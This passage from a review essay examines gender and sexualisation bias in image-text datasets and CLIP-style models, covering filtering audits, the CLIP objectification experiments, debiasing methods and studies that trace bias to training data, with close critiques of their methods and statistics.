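These errors matter for Re-LAION-5B because LAION used its classifier's scores to decide what to leave out of the "research-safe" version, with a stricter cutoff than Leu and colleagues tested. The number of harmless pictures of women it removed is unknown but could be large. If, for example, a tenth of the images in LAION-5B show only women and the classifier wrongly flags 19 per cent of them, those mistakes alone would amount to 1.9 per cent of the dataset, nearly two thirds of everything LAION removed. The true figure may be much lower, since ordinary web images differ from those in Conceptual Captions. Sorting a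 few thousand of the removed images by hand would give a better estimate.

### Whom CLIP filtering leaves out

Filters unrelated to sexual content can also change the gender balance. Hong and colleagues applied a CLIP filter to DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web, released in 2023 for research on data filtering. They used a version with 12.8 million pairs and kept the 30 per cent whose image and caption matched best.

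Captions with words for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. The researchers also ran Amazon's face-analysis software on a sample of 100,000 images and kept the roughly 11,000 with exactly one face. Before filtering, there were 42.1 per cent more male faces than female ones. Afterwards there were 63.9 per cent more, because images of male faces passed the filter about 3.8 percentage points more often.

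The face software can misjudge gender and recognises only two genders, so Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second method, which matches each face to photographs of people who had stated their own gender. With this method, 608 of 2,444 female faces (25 per cent) and 847 of 3,070 male faces (28 per cent) passed. The gap was smaller than in the first comparison but in the same direction.

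The overall figures combine age groups with opposite patterns. Among people who looked younger than 20, female faces were more common than male ones and passed the filter more often. Above that age the reverse was true, and older women did particularly badly. Similarly, a caption containing "girl" or "queen" was more likely to pass if it was about women than if it was about men, while "career", "technology" and "person" helped captions about men more.

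CLIP filtering may therefore leave a dataset in which the remaining women are younger and more often called girls, and "girl" is one of the words with sexual neighbours in GloVe. But these results do not prove that CLIP itself is biased against older women. Their pictures might come from websites with poorer alt text, and any filter that checks how well a caption fits would then drop them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the loss matters for later models whatever its cause.

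CommonPool also retains sexual material, although its makers ran NSFW filters on both the text and the images. Hong and colleagues looked up the websites behind about 400,000 pairs and found 4,104 pairs from sites that an internet security company classes as NSFW, a category that also includes violence and extremism. The CLIP filter passed 25 per cent of these, compared with 30 per cent of all pairs, so it does little to exclude such sites.

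These pairs include the 211 sexually explicit captions mentioned earlier, of which 11 passed the CLIP filter. At those rates, the full dataset would have nearly 7 million explicit captions, about 350,000 of which would pass, though the second estimate could easily be off by half. Both estimates leave out pornographic images with innocent captions, which the researchers did not look for.

### Newer datasets and combined filters

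In a second audit of CommonPool, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined privacy. They estimated that the face-blurring tool had missed at least 100 million images of real people, and that at least 136,000 images show someone's résumé. Users had downloaded CommonPool and related datasets more than 2.2 million times. The audit did not measure sexual content, but it is further evidence that a filter's mistakes add up in a dataset this large.

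*MONET*, a dataset released in May 2026 for training image generators, is much more selective, keeping 103.8 million of an initial 2.9 billion pairs. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) first discarded small and unattractive images from the largest sources. They then removed 1.29 million of the remaining LAION-2B-en pairs because they did not appear in the "research-safe" version of Re-LAION, and another 1.19 million images because at least one of three NSFW classifiers flagged them. These last two removals took out 2.1 per cent of the images. The researchers also searched by hand among images resembling known sexual ones and found nothing more to remove.

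Deleting every image that any classifier flags catches more pornography, because one classifier may detect what another misses, but it also deletes more harmless images. If three classifiers each wrongly flagged a different 1 per cent of harmless images, the combined rule would delete 3 per cent. Aubin and colleagues accept that their cautious approach may have removed some safe images.

At least one of the three classifiers has made more mistakes on women than on men when tested on art. The dating app Bumble developed it to detect nude pictures. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 3,173 artistic nudes, mostly from before 1950, and counted all of them as safe. Bumble's classifier flagged 7.7 per cent of the female nudes and 4.5 per cent of the male ones. NudeNet had a similar gap, at 8.3 and 5.5 per cent.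 OpenNSFW2 flagged far more of the art but treated the sexes almost equally, at 35.0 and 35.7 per cent.

Riccio and colleagues also tested the classifiers on about 3,000 pornographic images from Reddit. Bumble's classifier caught only 72 per cent, while the other two caught about 95 per cent. This is a good reason to combine Bumble's classifier with others, as Aubin and colleagues did, even though each added classifier may remove more harmless pictures of women.

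In an automated check of about 5 million MONET images, the numbers of women and men were roughly balanced. This is reassuring about the finished dataset, but showing that the filters treated women and men equally would require the same check on the images they removed. Even with balanced totals, the filters could have removed particular kinds of picture, such as women playing sport.

Aubin and colleagues also had several AI models write new captions for the images, which may affect sexual associations more than the deletions do. A pornographic picture that got through the filters would then have a caption describing what it shows, and an image generator trained on the new captions would be less exposed to the search terms that websites put in alt text. But the captioning models also learned from large collections of images and text, so they could introduce associations of their own.

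To test their selection, Aubin and colleagues trained one generator on MONET and another of the same design on an equal number of random images from the original 2.9 billion. The MONET version followed prompts better and produced more attractive images, but neither measure shows whether it sexualised women less.

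## Tests of CLIP for sexual objectification

Sexual objectification means treating a person as a body or a set of body parts and disregarding traits such as emotion. *The Sexual OBjectification and EMotion database* (Ruzzante, Monachesi and colleagues, 2021) reviews psychology experiments in which people attributed fewer human qualities to women in bikinis or underwear than to fully dressed women. Wolfe and colleagues tested nine CLIP models for a similar pattern. OpenAI trained eight of them on its unreleased data, and the open-source project OpenCLIP trained the ninth on LAION-400M. Because the eight OpenAI models share training data, agreement among them is weak evidence about web data in general.

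Three of the four experiments test CLIP's associations, either directly or through a captioning program. The fourth tests image generators.

### Clothing and the recognition of emotion

The photographs for the first experiment come from Ruzzante and colleagues' database, which contains 280 pictures of ten white women from a modelling agency, all with the same background and lighting. Each woman wore a black jumper in half of her pictures and a black bra in the other half. In both outfits she kept a neutral face and acted anger, sadness and happiness, each strongly and subtly. She posed for each expression with her hair loose and again with it tied back.

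For strongly acted anger, the association test compares the 20 photographs in the jumper with the 20 in the bra. The captions come in pairs that differ only in the emotion word, such as "angry woman" and "woman". The test calculates how much closer each photograph is to the angry captions than to the plain ones, and a positive d means this difference is larger on average for the photographs in the jumper.

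For anger, d was positive in every model and ranged from 0.14 to 1.37. It was significant in seven models when the women acted anger strongly and in six when they acted it subtly. If the gaps follow a normal curve, a d of 1.37 means that a randomly chosen photograph of a woman in the jumper leans more towards the angry captions than one of a woman in the bra about nine times out of ten. For sadness, d ranged from −0.13 to 1.61 and was significant in five models at each intensity. For happiness, d ranged from −1.08 to 1.26, with no consistent pattern.

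Wolfe and colleagues count six models with large effects at both intensities of anger. Only five meet their threshold of 0.80, because one model scored 0.78 for subtle anger. Likewise, five models had significant effects for sadness at each intensity, but only four had them at both. These corrections are small, and the overall result for anger remains strong.

It is less clear that CLIP fails to recognise the women's emotions. The bra alone might make a photograph less similar to the word "angry", whatever the woman's face shows. Running the angry captions on the database's neutral faces would test this. If the effect were just as large, it would have little to do with recognising expressions. The existing results provide some evidence against clothing as the sole explanation, since d was larger for strong anger than for subtle anger in eight of the nine models. Clothing alone should have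 had about the same effect at both intensities.

The acting is another possible cause. The women acted every emotion twice, first in a jumper and then in a bra, although Wolfe and colleagues write that clothing is the only difference between the two groups of photographs. If the women were tired or uncomfortable the second time and looked less angry, CLIP's detection of less anger would be accurate. Ruzzante and colleagues had 134 people judge the emotions in the pictures, but Wolfe and colleagues used the emotion each woman was told to show, so their test does not correct for differences in how well she showed it.

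The experiment also lacks photographs of men, because no equivalent database exists. A shirtless man or a woman in a clown costume might give a similar result, because almost any striking outfit might make CLIP's image vector reflect a person's expression less. The finding would still fit part of the definition of objectification, since the model gives less weight to a woman's emotions when she is partly undressed. But the experiment cannot show that this happens only to women, or that it happens because the clothing is sexual. Wolfe and colleagues expect stronger effects for women of other ethnic groups, which photographs of ten white women cannot test.

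Wolfe and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that works backwards from the similarity score to mark the regions of the image that contributed most to it. The caption was "a photo of a happy person", or the same with "angry" or "sad". On average, the marked regions covered only the face when the women wore the jumper, and both the face and the chest when they wore the bra. The researchers take this to mean that CLIP searches the women's bodies for signs of emotion. However, the chest may instead have contributed to the match with the word "person", which is also in the caption. Maps for "a photo of a person" would help to distinguish between these explanations.

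### Emotion words in generated captions

The second experiment tests whether an association is strong enough to change a program's output, which an effect size does not show. It uses Antarctic Captions, an open-source captioning program. The program compares CLIP's vector for an image with the vectors of 50,000 words and word pairs, and passes the closest matches to a language model, which writes captions from them. CLIP then ranks the captions by how well they fit the image.

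Wolfe and colleagues generated 1,000 captions for every photograph and counted words for the emotion the woman was acting, such as "scowling", "sad" or "smiling". These words appeared less than half as often when she wore a bra, and less than once per 1,000 captions when she wore a bra and acted angry. One caption described the woman as modelling for men, although she is alone in the picture.

The captions also mention happiness less often, which is surprising because the program used ViT-B/32, a CLIP model for which the association test found no significant effect for happiness. The captions' length could explain this, since a short caption that mentions a bra has less room to mention a smile, even if CLIP detects the smile equally well. Counting emotion words only in captions that don't mention clothing would show how much this matters. Whatever the cause, someone who relies on the captions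 misses the woman's emotion.

### Professionals and sexual descriptions

For the third experiment, Wolfe and colleagues searched Google for images of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives, and kept 20 results from each of the six searches. They left out pictures that were sexually suggestive, showed someone they recognised or showed more than one person. The captions were either job titles or descriptions of someone to kiss, undress or have sex with. A positive d means that CLIP associates images of women more strongly with the sexual captions, relative to the job titles, than it does images of men.

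Wolfe and colleagues count a significant effect in three of the nine models for scientists, seven for doctors and eight for executives, and the published values match these counts. The highest d was 0.65 for scientists, 1.11 for doctors and 1.20 for executives. With 20 images on each side, d has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a weaker association. Wolfe and colleagues modelled the experiment on a study in which people associated female scientists with sex more than they did male scientists. They say their results match that study, but the effect in CLIP was weakest for scientists.

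A positive d does not prove that CLIP associates professional women with sex. In an invented example, images of women and men are equally similar to the sexual captions (0.15), but images of women are less similar to the job titles (0.24) than images of men are (0.27). Subtracting the job similarity from the sexual similarity gives −0.09 for women and −0.12 for men, so d is positive even though the only difference between them is an ordinary stereotype about jobs.

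*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports OpenAI's own tests, in which CLIP attached the labels "executive" and "doctor" to men more often than to women. Business and medicine are also the two fields with the most significant results in the third experiment. Some of the effect in those fields may therefore come from the job titles rather than the sexual captions.

Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024) later addressed this weakness with *ML-EAT*, a version of the test that also reports the four average similarities behind d, one for each pairing of a group with a set of captions. For the third experiment, those averages would show whether women's images are closer to the sexual captions than men's images are. Their tests of CLIP used pleasant and unpleasant words, so this remains unknown.

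### Uneven results across the models

The table gives d for every model. "ViT" and "RN" are two designs of image encoder, and an asterisk marks a significant result. In the emotion columns, the first number is for strong expressions and the second for subtle ones.

| Model | Anger | Sadness | Happiness | Scientists | Doctors | Executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 1.09*, 1.12* | 0.95*, 1.42* | 0.22, 0.19 | 0.60* | 0.37 | 1.03* |
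| ViT-B/16 | 1.26*, 1.09* | 0.51*, 0.69* | 0.68*, 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.79* | 0.76* |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.26, 0.20 | 0.33, 0.20 | −1.08*, −0.43 | −0.07 | 1.11* | 0.68* |
| RN50 | 0.70*, 0.49 | 0.44, 0.52* | −0.24, −0.19 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 1.20* |
| RN101 | 1.11*, 0.78* | 0.96*, 0.68* | −0.29, −0.14 | 0.65* | 0.99* | 1.20* |
| RN50x4 | 0.29, 0.14 | −0.06, −0.13 | 0.05, −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.88* | 1.13* |
| RN50x16 | 1.26*, 0.84* | 0.39, 0.29 | 0.23, 0.06 | 0.14 | 1.02* | 0.80* |
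| RN50x64 | 1.06*, 0.82* | 0.63*, 0.29 | −0.13, 0.32 | −0.06 | 0.66* | 0.32 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.37*, 1.24* | 1.61*, 1.50* | 1.26*, 0.82* | 0.62* | 0.86* | 0.89* |

ViT-L/14 matters most for image generation because the first version of Stable Diffusion uses its text encoder. Its effects for anger and sadness are small and not significant. For strongly acted happiness the effect is reversed: photographs of women in the bra are more strongly associated with the happy captions than photographs of women in the jumper. But ViT-L/14 has the largest effect of the nine models for doctors. RN50x4 has no significant effect for any emotion but large effects for doctors and executives, while RN50x64 has large effects for anger and the weakest effect of the nine for executives.

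The two experiments therefore do not seem to measure a single tendency that is stronger in some CLIP models than in others. A result for one model is also a poor predictor of the result for another, even when both were trained on the same data. Applying these results to Stable Diffusion is further complicated because each value depends on both CLIP's image encoder and its text encoder, while the generator receives only the text encoder's output.

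Wolfe and colleagues suggest that the results for happiness differ because happy faces are so common online that CLIP treats them as the default. They also suggest that "happy" may describe the viewer's pleasure. The second explanation would fit ViT-L/14, but it predicts a reversed effect in most models, and only one has a significant reversal. OpenCLIP has a large effect in the opposite direction.

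OpenCLIP has the highest value in every emotion column. It has the same basic design as OpenAI's ViT-B/32, so the higher values may come from its different training data, although one pair of models is not enough to establish that.

### Backgrounds and objects as hidden cues

Photographs of women and men from the web differ in more than the gender of the people in them. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four collections of photographs that researchers often use to measure gender bias. They trained classifiers to predict a person's gender from either a list of the objects in the picture or the background with the person blacked out. The classifiers reached 71 to 81 per cent accuracy with the object lists and 58 to 66 per cent with the backgrounds, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

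They then altered these features and measured CLIP's bias again. Their measure takes a neutral caption, such as "a photo of a doctor", and finds the 1,000 closest images in a collection with equal numbers of women and men:

MaxSkew = log (share of the more common gender / 0.5)

If 700 of the 1,000 images show men, the score is log 1.4, or 0.34. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed the score by 16.6 per cent on average for ViT-B/32, and slightly blurring the background changed it by up to 43 per cent. Changes in lighting, which is only weakly linked to gender, usually had little effect. Some models' bias rankings also changed.

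Hirota and colleagues' conclusion that such benchmarks do not reliably measure gender bias is a little too strong for CLIP. In the example with 700 men, a change of 16.6 per cent would mean about 660 or 740 men, still a clear majority. The size of the measured bias is uncertain, but much of it remains after the alterations.

The objection is more serious for the third experiment of Wolfe and colleagues, which has only 20 images in each group, not matched for background, clothing, pose or make-up. If male executives more often sit in an office, for example, the office could bring their pictures closer to "CEO". A few unusual pictures could also change the effect size d considerably. The experiment therefore cannot separate CLIP's response to a woman from its response to the way professional women are photographed for websites. This distinction matters a great deal for the claim that CLIP itself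 sexualises women in these jobs, though it may matter little in an image search, where real pictures contain both the woman and the style of photography.

Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing each bias score with a measure of how much it changes when the images are altered. Wolfe and colleagues supplied links to their images, so others could blur the backgrounds and repeat the test. Differences between the women or backgrounds are much less likely to have affected the first experiment, since both groups of images show the same women against the same background.

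### Appearance words and sexual words in other tests

In OpenAI's own tests, Agarwal and colleagues gave the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP photographs of members of the United States Congress and labels that three commercial image-recognition services had produced for the same pictures. CLIP attached labels for hair and appearance, such as "blonde" and "brown hair", to women more often than to men. The only occupations it attached more often to women were "judge" and three terms for television news presenters.

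These results depend on how probable a label must be to count. When Agarwal and colleagues lowered the threshold from 4 per cent to 0.5 per cent, words such as "suit" and "tie" appeared for men. With a separate list of 300 occupations, the lower threshold also produced "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The emphasis on women's looks resembles the beauty and fashion clusters in GloVe, but Agarwal and colleagues report no sexual labels. "Blonde" may also be accurate, in which case the bias is that CLIP mentions it more often for women.

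The choice of labels also had a large effect. In a test on photographs of faces, CLIP assigned 35.0 per cent of children aged three to nine to categories for criminals or animals. Radford and colleagues report that this fell to 4.3 per cent when the list of categories also included "child". In their third experiment, Wolfe and colleagues gave CLIP only job titles and sexual descriptions, so adding neutral captions such as "a woman in an office" might change those results too.

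*Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a much wider vocabulary. Its word list, So-B-IT, contains 374 words in categories such as appearance, behaviour, crime and occupation. The researchers put each word into a caption and compared the caption with photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by gender and ethnic group. Because the photographs show mainly faces, revealing clothes can hardly affect the result, but the test would also miss associations that depend on women's bodies.

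Each word's score is how much closer its caption was to one group's faces than to everyone else's, divided by the spread over all faces. In an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, the words most associated with women in their categories included "pretty" (0.68), "bossy" (0.60), "sassy" (0.71) and "princess" (1.09). For men they included "handsome" (1.19), "ambitious" (0.53) and "terrorist" (0.75). The model therefore also associates men with words about looks, although people mostly use "handsome" for men anyway.

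The list also includes "sexy", "promiscuous" and "hypersexual", but Hamidieh and colleagues do not discuss separate results for them. Each word's association with women in this model can be no higher than that of the highest-scoring word in its category, which is 0.68 for "sexy" (set by "pretty"), 0.60 for "promiscuous" (set by "bossy") and 0.71 for "hypersexual" (set by "sassy"). These limits rule out very strong associations with women's faces, but not moderate ones.

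A method called inversion gives more direct evidence of sexual associations. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) started with an image of random noise and adjusted it until its CLIP vector closely matched that of a short text. They used OpenAI's ViT-B/16 to make 100 images for each of several celebrities' names, then ran the images through Stable Diffusion's safety checker. The checker flagged images for female celebrities especially often, including 94 of the 100 for one actress. When the text specified that a successful student was female, many of the images showed partial nudity.

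Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that these images do not reproduce CLIP's normal behaviour. The checker is also a weak test of them, because Leu and colleagues found it biased against harmless photographs of women. The checker also flagged images made from harmless texts about scenery and maps, so some flags may be side effects of inversion.

In a second test, which did not use the checker, Kazemi and colleagues compared the actress's name with nearly 12,000 words, including common English words and obscene ones, and found several sexual terms among the closest. This is close to the association that Caliskan and colleagues warned about, because CLIP's text encoder places innocent text near sexual vocabulary. However, the actress is known for a series of erotic films, which may partly explain the result. A comparison between women and men would be fairer if it used the names of actors who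 play similar kinds of roles.

The safety checker flagged fewer images when Kazemi and colleagues used a model trained on LAION-2B, but the number rose again with one trained on LAION-400M. This suggests that the training data affects the results. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* examines this link more directly.

### Newer encoders and debiasing methods

Google's SigLIP models do the same job as CLIP, and the second generation, which Google trained on data adjusted to reduce bias, scores much lower on one measure of gender bias. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports representation bias, which measures how far a model associates unrelated objects, such as cars, with one gender. It fell from 35.5 in SigLIP to 7.3 in SigLIP 2 for the large version of the model, but only from 35.6 to 19.4 for a smaller version. The score does not measure whether a model associates women with sexual descriptions,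 since a model could link cars equally with women and men and still link women with pornography.

Other recent tests also focus on ordinary stereotypes. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) compares photographs of faces with phrases for occupations and everyday activities. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) found that a multilingual CLIP model with a single shared encoder carried English gender stereotypes into Turkish, Farsi and Finnish, which have no grammatical gender. Sexual associations might carry over in the same way, but that would need a separate test.

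*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models that answer questions about images, using pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. Three of the models almost always described these workers neutrally, but when forced to guess their gender, all four mostly answered "male", even for hairdressers and babysitters. For some occupations, the models' internal representations leaned female even though the answer was male. A similar test for sexual associations would therefore have to examine a model's internal representations as well as its answers, because a model trained to write polite descriptions could still contain such associations.

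Methods for debiasing CLIP mostly aim to make its results equal for different groups. DebiasCLIP, one of four models Hamidieh and colleagues tested, adds learned vectors to each text prompt to reduce gender bias. It had the lowest gender bias of the four but the highest racial bias. For example, "terrorist" was more strongly associated with Middle Eastern men after debiasing.

Two methods aim to reduce bias in CLIP without retraining it. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) adapts the model while it is in use, and its fairness tests cover gender and age. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) calculates a correction directly, without training data, and reports fairer results when CLIP sorts images into categories or searches for them. Neither evaluation appears to include sexual descriptions.

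Methods of this kind might reduce the effect in the third experiment, which compares women with men, but there is no direct reason to expect them to change the first, in which every photograph shows a woman. A model could treat women and men equally on average and still match emotion words less well to a woman in a bra than to the same woman in a jumper. Nobody appears to have repeated Wolfe and colleagues' experiments on SigLIP 2 or on a debiased CLIP model. The photographs of women are free for researchers to use, but a proper comparison would also need a matching set of photographs of men.

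## How far the training data predicts a model's gender bias

Wolfe and colleagues found sexualised associations in several CLIP models, but their tests could not trace those associations to the training data. That requires a record of who appears in the training images and which words accompany them, and LAION-400M came without one. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides this record and uses it to test how well the dataset predicts gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion.

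### The people in LAION-400M

Some of the dataset's links had stopped working by September 2022, but the researchers downloaded 375.7 million of the image-text pairs, about 91 per cent. They ran a program that draws a box around each person it detects. In a hand check of 200 images, 82.5 per cent had correct boxes, 10 per cent had a box around something other than a person, and 7.5 per cent had a person without a box. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels do not reliably match human judgements below that size. This left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images.

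The researchers needed a gender classifier that could handle blurred and crowded pictures. Three AI models that answer questions about images labelled 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers took 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all with the same label from all three models, and trained a smaller classifier on most of them. It matched the agreed label on 97.2 per cent of the boxes held back from training. This probably overstates its accuracy, since boxes on which three models agree tend to be easy. On two collections with human labels, its accuracy was 95 and 90 per cent.

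Two people also labelled 648 of the images by hand. The classifier never confused women with men in this sample. Its typical mistake was to assign a gender where the annotators saw no clear one, sometimes based on clothing when most of the person was hidden. The labels describe how people look, which may differ from how they identify, and include no category for non-binary people.

About 42 per cent of the boxes show men, 35 per cent show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Only 17 per cent of the images show both women and men, so a caption usually accompanies people of one gender, which makes it easier for a model to link the caption's words with that gender. The larger share of men may come from the web, from LAION's use of CLIP as a filter, or from both. Hong and colleagues found that such a filter increased the male share of another dataset.

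### Predicting a model's lean from captions

The main test covers 2,261 words for social categories that each occur in at least 100 captions. Most are occupations and roles, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, Girrbach and colleagues found the captions that contain it, kept those whose images show only women or only men, and calculated the share of those images that show women.

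The researchers then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associate the same word with women, using the SC-WEAT with two sets of photographs in place of the gender words. For Stable Diffusion, they put each word in a short, neutral prompt. They generated pictures until they had 100 that showed exactly one person of recognisable gender, or had made 500 in total, and calculated the share of women.

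The dataset predicted gender bias well in both CLIP and Stable Diffusion. For CLIP, the correlation was 0.84 when the test photographs came from LAION-400M (R², or explained variance, was 0.71), and 0.75 (R² 0.57) and 0.80 (R² 0.64) with two other sets of images. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. For two early versions of Stable Diffusion, the correlation was 0.80 and R² was 0.64 and 0.63.

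R² measures how much a straight line based on the share of women in the data improves on guessing the model's average lean for every word. If the squared errors add up to 100 when guessing the average and to 36 when using the line, R² is 0.64. The typical error shrinks by less, to 60 per cent of its former size, because the errors are squared and the square root of 0.36 is 0.6.

A model can also distort the data consistently and still have a high R². If, for every word, a generator drew women 20 percentage points less often than they appear in the data, a straight line would fit perfectly and R² would be 1. Stable Diffusion and CLIP seem to do something like this. Many categories that appear mostly with women in LAION-400M produce mostly men in Stable Diffusion, and words that appear about equally with women and men tend to be associated more with men in CLIP.

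### What the line does not explain

Some of the unexplained 30 to 40 per cent is probably measurement error. A word with only 100 usable images, half of them showing women, has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Some captions also use a word in a sense unrelated to the person in the picture. This may be why the fit was weaker for a second list of 356 words, taken from Hamidieh and colleagues, which includes many adjectives. Changing only the test photographs moved R² between 0.57 and 0.71. The highest value came from images in the dataset that the CLIP models had trained on, and that training may have raised the result.

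When Girrbach and colleagues replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, R² rose by only one to three percentage points. They consider indirect co-occurrence a more promising explanation for the remaining variation. A word that rarely accompanies pictures of women may still become associated with women if it often appears alongside words that frequently accompany such pictures. GloVe learns from shared neighbours in much the same way. The remaining variation could also come from the training process, which may strengthen some associations more than others.

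The CLIP result is stronger evidence of inheritance than an ordinary correlation, because a CLIP model trained from scratch on LAION-400M has no other source of information about sailors or nurses. Its associations with those words must come from the data in some way. However, the correlation cannot prove that this particular count is the cause. Other features of the data that vary with the count, such as the backgrounds in which women and men appear, could contribute to these associations.

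Stable Diffusion is a less direct case because its developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, but these early versions use a text encoder that OpenAI trained on its own unreleased image-text pairs. The good fit suggests that gender patterns are similar across these web collections. It is not enough to determine whether the generator's bias comes from the text encoder or from the generator's own training images.

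### Sexual terms remain untested

Most of the 2,261 words are occupations and roles, and Girrbach and colleagues report no separate result for sexual words. The closest results they report are for two small groups of charged words, 59 crime terms and 42 personality traits. Nearly all the crime terms lean male in both the dataset and CLIP, but within each group the dataset poorly predicted how strongly words lean in CLIP. One reason may be that there is little variation to predict when almost every word leans the same way. The same could be true of sexual words if most of them lean female, so the R² for occupations may not apply to them.

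The measure is also poorly suited to detecting the link that Caliskan and colleagues feared between innocent words and pornography. Suppose "wife" occurs in 100,000 captions, 5,000 of which belong to pornographic images. Nearly all the single-gender images would show women with or without those 5,000, so the share of women would hardly change. Detecting the link requires comparing the share of sexual images among those captioned "wife" with the share among those captioned "husband". The gender labels, which the researchers provide on request, would help, but someone would still need a reliable way to identify the sexual images.

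### Why captions of women score as more positive

Another result seems to contradict the audits that found sexual and abusive captions. Girrbach and colleagues scored the alt text with VADER, which rates sentiment using a word list and simple rules. Among captions that weren't neutral, 21 per cent of those for images of women were negative, compared with 33 per cent for men. The average score was also more positive for women, at 0.12 against 0.06.

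The most likely explanation is that sentiment scores do not measure sexualisation. The researchers tested this fairly well by also running pysentimiento, the program Birhane and colleagues had used to find hateful captions. Its sentiment classifier agreed with VADER, but its hate-speech detector gave consistently higher scores to captions for images of women, and many of the captions it rated most hateful were sexual. Captions about women can therefore be more positive on average and still contain more explicit or abusive text. The pleasantness of words associated with women in GloVe similarly hid the sexual clusters.

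Crime-related words explain some of the gap. They lower the sentiment score, and images whose captions contain them show men 57 per cent more often than men's share of the dataset would predict. The hate-speech result also needs some caution, because the detector's makers trained it on abuse of women and immigrants, so it may miss abuse of men. The researchers do not report what share of women's and men's captions is sexual.

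The study's list of topics is puzzling in a similar way, because those most associated with women include beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers and traditional music, but not pornography. The topics come from descriptions that an AI model wrote of each person, not from the alt text. Another program matched patterns in those descriptions to a list of 2,392 subject labels from Google and a news-industry standard.

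Sexual content could easily be lost at the first step, when a model captioned the images. The researchers instructed the captioning model to use plain, objective and scientific language, and its developers had trained it to avoid inappropriate text. It might therefore describe only a woman's hair, pose and surroundings in a pornographic picture. This is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not repeat the topic analysis on the alt text. CLIP was also trained on the alt text rather than these captions, so the topics are weak evidence about the words it associates with women.

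The ranking method may also have hidden a sexual theme. It uses pointwise mutual information to find the topics most typical of each of 14 groups defined by gender and ethnicity. Suppose women make up 45 per cent of all the people and South Asian women 2 per cent. A topic in which half the people are South Asian women scores log (0.5/0.02), or 3.2, for that group. A topic in which 90 per cent of the people are women, with the usual ethnic mix, scores only log (0.9/0.45), or 0.7, for every group of women. Themes common to all women therefore tend to rank below themes tied to one ethnic group.

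### Comparing models trained on different data

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 CLIP models to find the sources of bias. The models were trained on 26 datasets, used 55 architectures, and ranged from about 100 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 26 tests of whether it associated one group more than another with pleasant words or pictures. The comparisons included women with men, Black with White Americans, and young with old people, as well as flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons.

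A regression then estimated the influence of each factor while holding the others constant. The choice of dataset had a clear effect. Compared with models trained on CC12M, a dataset of 12 million image-text pairs whose makers had removed people's names, effect sizes were on average 0.33 higher for models trained on LAION data and 0.35 higher for those trained on OpenAI's data. Architecture, model size and dataset size had no statistically significant effect. The result for dataset size is less certain because many datasets come in only one size, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from that of the dataset itself.

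The largest increase, 0.61, came from datasets in which a neural network had chosen the image-text pairs that would best improve performance. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for quality makes bias worse. But the increases for the other filtered collections they single out, CommonPool and DataComp, were 0.40 and 0.36, barely above LAION's, so much of the evidence for their conclusion comes from one family of datasets.

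The regression also counts a preference for flowers over insects as bias. A model that recognises pictures better might score higher on that test without treating any group of people worse. Models that performed better across 35 image classification and retrieval tasks did have larger effects in the flower and instrument tests, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. In the tests on people, however, the only significant positive correlation was 0.35, for race when both the groups and the attributes were images. Two of the gender tests had negative correlations, of −0.51 and −0.27, so pleasantness shifted towards men as performance improved. The evidence that better models have more social bias is thus much weaker than the paper's abstract implies.

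Sarridis and Kompatsiaris (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 models and also found that training data mattered more consistently than model size. In their tests, however, models trained on curated datasets did better, by up to 25 per cent, in accuracy on the group of images that a model handles worst. This measure shows whether a model makes mistakes when a familiar cue is misleading. Careful data selection could improve that accuracy while strengthening associations with pleasantness. Neither study measured sexual associations, which a test of pleasantness can miss, as a sentiment score can.

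### Changing the data and training again

The clearest way to establish that training data causes a bias is to change the data, train a new model and measure the bias again. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues did this in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. They estimated how much each article in 20 years of the *New York Times* contributed to a WEAT score, which measured whether science words were closer to male terms than arts words were. After they removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most, less than 1 per cent of the total, the effect size in a retrained word2vec embedding fell from 1.35 to 0.11. In GloVe, removing 0.07 per cent of the articles reversed the direction of the bias.

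Removing random documents had almost no effect, so the change came from the content of the chosen articles. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related words. This is direct evidence that indirect co-occurrence matters. But the small percentages make gender bias look easier to remove than it is. Brunet and colleagues found that the articles mainly shifted the vectors of a few rare test words, such as "hers" and "astronomy", which can be enough to change the whole effect size.

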